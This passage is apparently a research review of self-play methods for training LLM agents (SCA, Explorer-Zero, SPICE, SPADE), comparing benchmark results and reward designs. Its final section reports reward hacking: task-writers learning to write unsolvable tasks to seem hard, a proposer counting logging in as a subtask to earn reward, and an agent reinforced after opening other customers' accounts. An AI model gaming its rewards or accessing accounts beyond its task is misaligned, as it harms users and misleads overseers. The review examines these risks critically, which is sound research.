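The closest thing to an independent test of SCA comes from researchers with a competing method. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) reimplemented SCA as a baseline in *Explorer-Zero*, using newer Qwen3 models and three environments that Zhou and colleagues had not tried. ALFWorld is a simulated household described in text, where an agent might have to cool a plate in the fridge and put it in a cabinet. ScienceWorld is a similar text world for science tasks. AppWorld is a set of simulated apps, such as a music service and a to-do list, which the agent operates by writing code.

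The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved and the model's size in billions of parameters. R-Zero, another self-play method, trains its task-writer and treats the most common outcome among several attempts as correct.

| Training | ALFWorld (4B) | ScienceWorld (4B) | AppWorld (30B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| SCA | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
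| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

SCA at least doubled the success rate in every column, so its benefits aren't limited to Llama or the four environments in the 2025 paper. These scores may understate how well SCA works, because researchers seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. The gains are larger than the original ones, perhaps because Qwen3 is a stronger starting model, but the experiment doesn't test that.

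Human-written tasks still worked better than either method, though AppWorld's creators reported that theirs took five months of work. The last row suggests that self-generated tasks are useful even where human-written ones exist. However, that run had 200 steps of self-play before its 150 steps on human tasks, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

### Two weaknesses

Explorer-Zero targets two features of SCA. One is the fixed Challenger, which has no incentive to write harder tasks as the Executor improves.

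The other is the all-or-nothing reward. GRPO, the online method that Explorer-Zero uses, compares each attempt with the others at the same task. For attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$, the training signal is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

and it is set to zero if all the rewards are equal. With rewards of 0 and 1, this happens when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$ and makes $G$ attempts, the chance of getting no signal is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a success rate of 1%, 16 attempts give no signal about 85% of the time, and 64 attempts still give none 53% of the time. Getting below 5% takes at least 299 attempts per task. Rejection fine-tuning has the same problem with hard tasks.

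Explorer-Zero's task-writer, called the proposer, works like this:

1. It explores the environment and announces a task it means to carry out.
2. It carries out the task itself. When it completes a meaningful part, it records a subtask, and the system saves the state of the environment at that point.
3. It submits a final description of the task, and the system saves the final state.
4. A second model, the solver, starts from the same initial state and sees only the description. It earns 1 if its final state matches the saved one. Otherwise it earns the fraction of subtasks whose saved states it reached.

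An attempt that completes two of three subtasks earns 2/3 instead of 0. In AppWorld, the share of attempts that earned nothing ended near 22%, compared with 39% without subtasks. The proposer also doesn't write a verification function, which avoids the risk of one that is too loose. Because the proposer has done the task itself, the task is known to be possible. This restores an assurance that Alice gave Bob in asymmetric self-play.

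The main term of the proposer's reward is $1 - |2\hat p - 1|$, where $\hat p$ is the solver's success rate over eight attempts. This term is 1 when the solver succeeds half the time and 0 when it always or never succeeds. The proposer receives another 0.3 for each distinct subtask and 0.3 for each type of action it uses. The two models train in turn for four rounds.

Partial credit can give full reward to unfinished work when a task has only one subtask. In one ALFWorld task, the proposer took a plate from a cabinet, cooled it in the fridge, recorded "Cool a plate" as the only subtask and put the plate back. A solver that cools the plate and then stops has completed every subtask, so the reward rule produces a false positive by giving it 1, the same as a solver that finishes the task. Liu and colleagues note in an appendix that such ties can occur, but the method did well despite them.

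They also tested simpler versions. When the proposer wrote tasks without acting first, the trained agent solved 29.5% of the tasks in AppWorld and 4.8% in ScienceWorld, where the untrained model solved 7.0%. When the proposer explored and carried out its tasks, the scores rose to 45.8% and 24.7%. Adding subtasks raised them to 59.7% and 42.9%. This supports SCA's premise that a task-writer should try the tools first. But exploration may not account for the whole difference, because the first version also had a weaker check, which used the most common final state among the solver's attempts.

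The middle version, which had a trained proposer and all-or-nothing rewards, scored below SCA in both environments. Explorer-Zero's lead over SCA therefore seems to depend on the subtasks, and training the proposer may matter less than the first criticism suggests.

### The group's own trained Challenger

Sukhbaatar, Weston and Li had already trained a Challenger a year earlier. Their most recent joint work on self-generated tasks appears to be *SPICE* (2025), by Liu, Jin and colleagues, which came out four months after SCA and concerns reasoning questions instead of tools. (Its first author, Bo Liu, is not the Tianyu Liu who led Explorer-Zero.)

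In SPICE, the Challenger reads a document, writes a question and takes the answer from the text. The same model then has to answer without seeing the document. It makes eight attempts, and the Challenger's reward depends on $v$, the variance of the eight results when 1 stands for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$r = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(v - 0.25)^2}{0.02}\right).$$

If four of the eight answers are right, $v$ is 0.25 and the reward is 1. The reward is about 0.82 if two are right, and about 0.04 if all or none are right. Given a passage about the solar system, an early Challenger asked for the Moon's diameter, which the passage stated. A later Challenger invented an alien moon that produces perfect eclipses and asked how far away the aliens' star must be.

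Training with SPICE raised Qwen3-4B's average on a set of mathematics and reasoning tests from 35.8% to 44.9%. With questions from a fixed Challenger eight times larger, the model reached 43.0%. Freezing the model's own Challenger also slowed its progress. Unlike the Explorer-Zero results, these are fairly direct evidence that training the task-writer helps, though the questions had short answers.

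In another comparison, using the documents also raised the model's score, from 40.7% to 43.9%. Liu and colleagues conclude that self-improvement needs an outside source of information. Without one, they argue, a model soon stagnates because its factual errors build up and its task-writer knows nothing that its solver doesn't. In SCA, the tools and the database provide that information.

### Writing the whole environment

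SCA still needs people to build the shop, including its tools, its database and a way to reset it. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to have the model do this work too. Bo Liu also led this project, at the University of Washington. The model writes a complete environment as a Python program. For tool use, the program contains simulated tools, the data they act on, and three to five customer requests that arrive one at a time, each with its own check. The same model then learns to act in that environment.

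Along with each environment $e$, the model writes a hint $h$, such as a plan of the steps required. The agent plays the environment with and without the hint, and the basic reward for designing it is the difference between the two average scores:

$$r_D(e) = \bar r_A(e \mid h) - \bar r_A(e).$$

In one game about audio settings, the agent averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, a difference of 0.35. The difference is near zero when the agent has mastered an environment or fails even with the hint. The prompt forbids the designer from putting the exact answer in the hint, since that would produce a large difference without teaching the agent anything useful. This difference makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on whether the agent wins roughly half the time, much as in SPICE and Explorer-Zero.

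Tool-use training raised Qwen3-30B's average score from 49.0% to 54.7% on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a test of function calling, and from 62.0% to 75.9% on ACEBench-Agent, another tool-use test. On τ²-bench, the successor to TauBench, the model's average rose from 49.0% to 52.6%, with gains of 3.5 points in both Retail and Airline.

These gains are modest, but they bear on whether self-training teaches skills that transfer to other environments, which the SCA experiments left open. SCA's agents practised in the same shop where they were tested and mostly learned its quirks. SPADE's agent practised in invented environments and improved in others, so it must have learned something more general. However, the design prompt described the kind of task in the tests, though it included none of the test tasks themselves.

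SPADE is harder to compare with other methods. In the tool-use experiments, Liu and colleagues compared the trained models with the untrained ones, but they took other systems' scores from other papers, and some of those systems used different base models. Another system, AgentScaler, has a higher τ²-bench score, 61.8%.

In more controlled comparisons on games, the full SPADE method raised an average over eight reasoning and coding tests from 50.2% to 58.3%. Training on a fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, gave 53.0%. Without documents to draw on, SPADE reached 53.5%, and at one point its designer produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. When the researchers stopped training the designer and also removed its record of past environments, the average fell to 40.5%, well below the untrained model's score, so self-generated practice can do harm even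 when every environment runs.

### What does running code add?

A model that trains on its own judgement can only improve if it is better at recognizing good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a measurement, the generation-verification gap. For a model $f$ that answers and a verifier $g$ that filters the answers, it is

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w_g]) - J(f),$$

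where $J(f)$ is the average score of all the answers and $J(f[w_g])$ is the average score after filtering. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 answers right. It then reviews them and keeps 50, of which 30 are right. Accuracy has risen from 40% to 60%, so the gap is 20 points, and training on the 50 answers could bring the model close to 60%. If the gap is zero, the model has nothing to gain from its own verdicts.

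Song and colleagues measured the gap in models from 2023 and 2024 that checked their own work. The smallest models had almost none. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point for every model size, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On mathematics problems, repeating the cycle of answering, filtering and training shrank the gap to almost nothing within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size, and the answers became less varied. The researchers point out that a model can't be expected to keep improving forever in a loop that adds no new information.

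Their sudoku experiment shows most clearly what code could add. Qwen-2 7B solved 2.1% of small 4-by-4 puzzles, and checking its own answers didn't help. A few lines of Python can check such a puzzle without error. If that program filtered the answers, every one it kept would be correct, and the gap would be as large as possible. In the shop, code also adds new information by reading the database.

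In SCA, however, the model has to write the program, and the example solution and failure cases can't catch a misunderstanding that affects the whole task. Suppose the instruction is to return the customer's latest order, and the Challenger takes this to mean the last one delivered instead of the last one placed. The verification function, solution and failure cases will be consistent with one another, so the task will pass the filter.

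*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how far an agent's own checks are from correct ones. Instead of retraining, the agent in this study revises its written instructions while a second agent uses tools to inspect what it has done. On a test of bank support, this method solved 49.5% of tasks, compared with 46.0% when the second agent couldn't inspect anything. The researchers also tested an older method for improving agents, which solved 41.2% when it relied on its own observations and 56.4% when it could see the benchmark's scores. Inspecting the real state helped, but an agent guided by the benchmark's scores still did much better.

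### Could the improvement continue?

There is a reasonable case that self-training could go further. SCA's main experiments used one small model, one batch of tasks and one round of training, and later methods have improved on each part. A better agent should be able to explore further and write better tasks, which could train a still better agent. Code ties the rewards to something outside the model, so the loop need not stall for the reason Song and colleagues identified. The benefit may also grow with the size of the model. In the games experiments, SPADE's gain over the untrained model was 5.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 8.1 at 30 billion, while training on a fixed set of self-written games added about 1.2 points at either size.

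But Zhou and colleagues did not test whether SCA's trained Executor would write better tasks if put back in the Challenger's place. Explorer-Zero ran for four rounds and SPADE for 400 steps, which is too short to show whether their gains would continue or eventually level off. People also still supply important parts. They built the environments that SCA and Explorer-Zero need, wrote the documents that SPICE and SPADE need, and designed the training algorithms that all four use. Liu and colleagues add that SPADE's designer cannot write environments more complex than its base model can express.

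There is also a trade-off between task variety and reliable checking. According to *Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an environment with precise checks keeps the model in a narrow domain, while a model that invents tasks freely has no dependable way to check them. The paper's compromise is a growing library of skills, each with its own validation code.

### A completed task is not necessarily a safe one

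In their broader-impact statement, Zhou and colleagues concede that their models struggle with simple jobs such as booking flights and processing returns, but say that future self-improvement methods, starting from better models, may produce "superhuman capabilities". This recalls the 2024 paper's thesis about superhuman feedback. To reduce the risks, they call for research on aligning strong models with human values and preserving those values while the models improve themselves, which their own experiments don't address.

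Sukhbaatar and his four co-authors share responsibility for that statement. He has no known separate statement about the method's prospects or dangers. His profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and research, lists 32 papers but no comments by him.

SCA's reward depends only on how an attempt ends and has no term for safety. If an agent opens three other customers' accounts before it finds the right one, the database ends up the same as if it had opened only the right one, and the reward is 1. Rejection fine-tuning then makes every action in that attempt more likely, including opening the wrong accounts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in Explorer-Zero, whose checks measure whether a task is complete, not whether it is "safe or appropriate". They recommend access controls and human oversight for any use outside the benchmarks.

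A model trained to pass a check can learn to exploit it. This applies to task-writers as well as solvers once both are rewarded. Huang and colleagues warn that a task-writer rewarded only for difficulty often learns to write faulty or unsolvable tasks, which look hard because the solver keeps failing. They therefore accept a task only if the solver's most common answer matches the task-writer's. This excludes many impossible tasks, but also sound ones that the solver usually gets wrong.

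One small example comes from Explorer-Zero, whose proposer earns a reward of 0.3 for each distinct subtask and is instructed not to count routine preparation such as logging in. Late in training, while creating a task about a music playlist, the proposer recorded logging in as a subtask anyway, and the filter accepted it. This may have been a mistake, but it earned the same reward as useful work, so training would encourage the proposer to repeat it.
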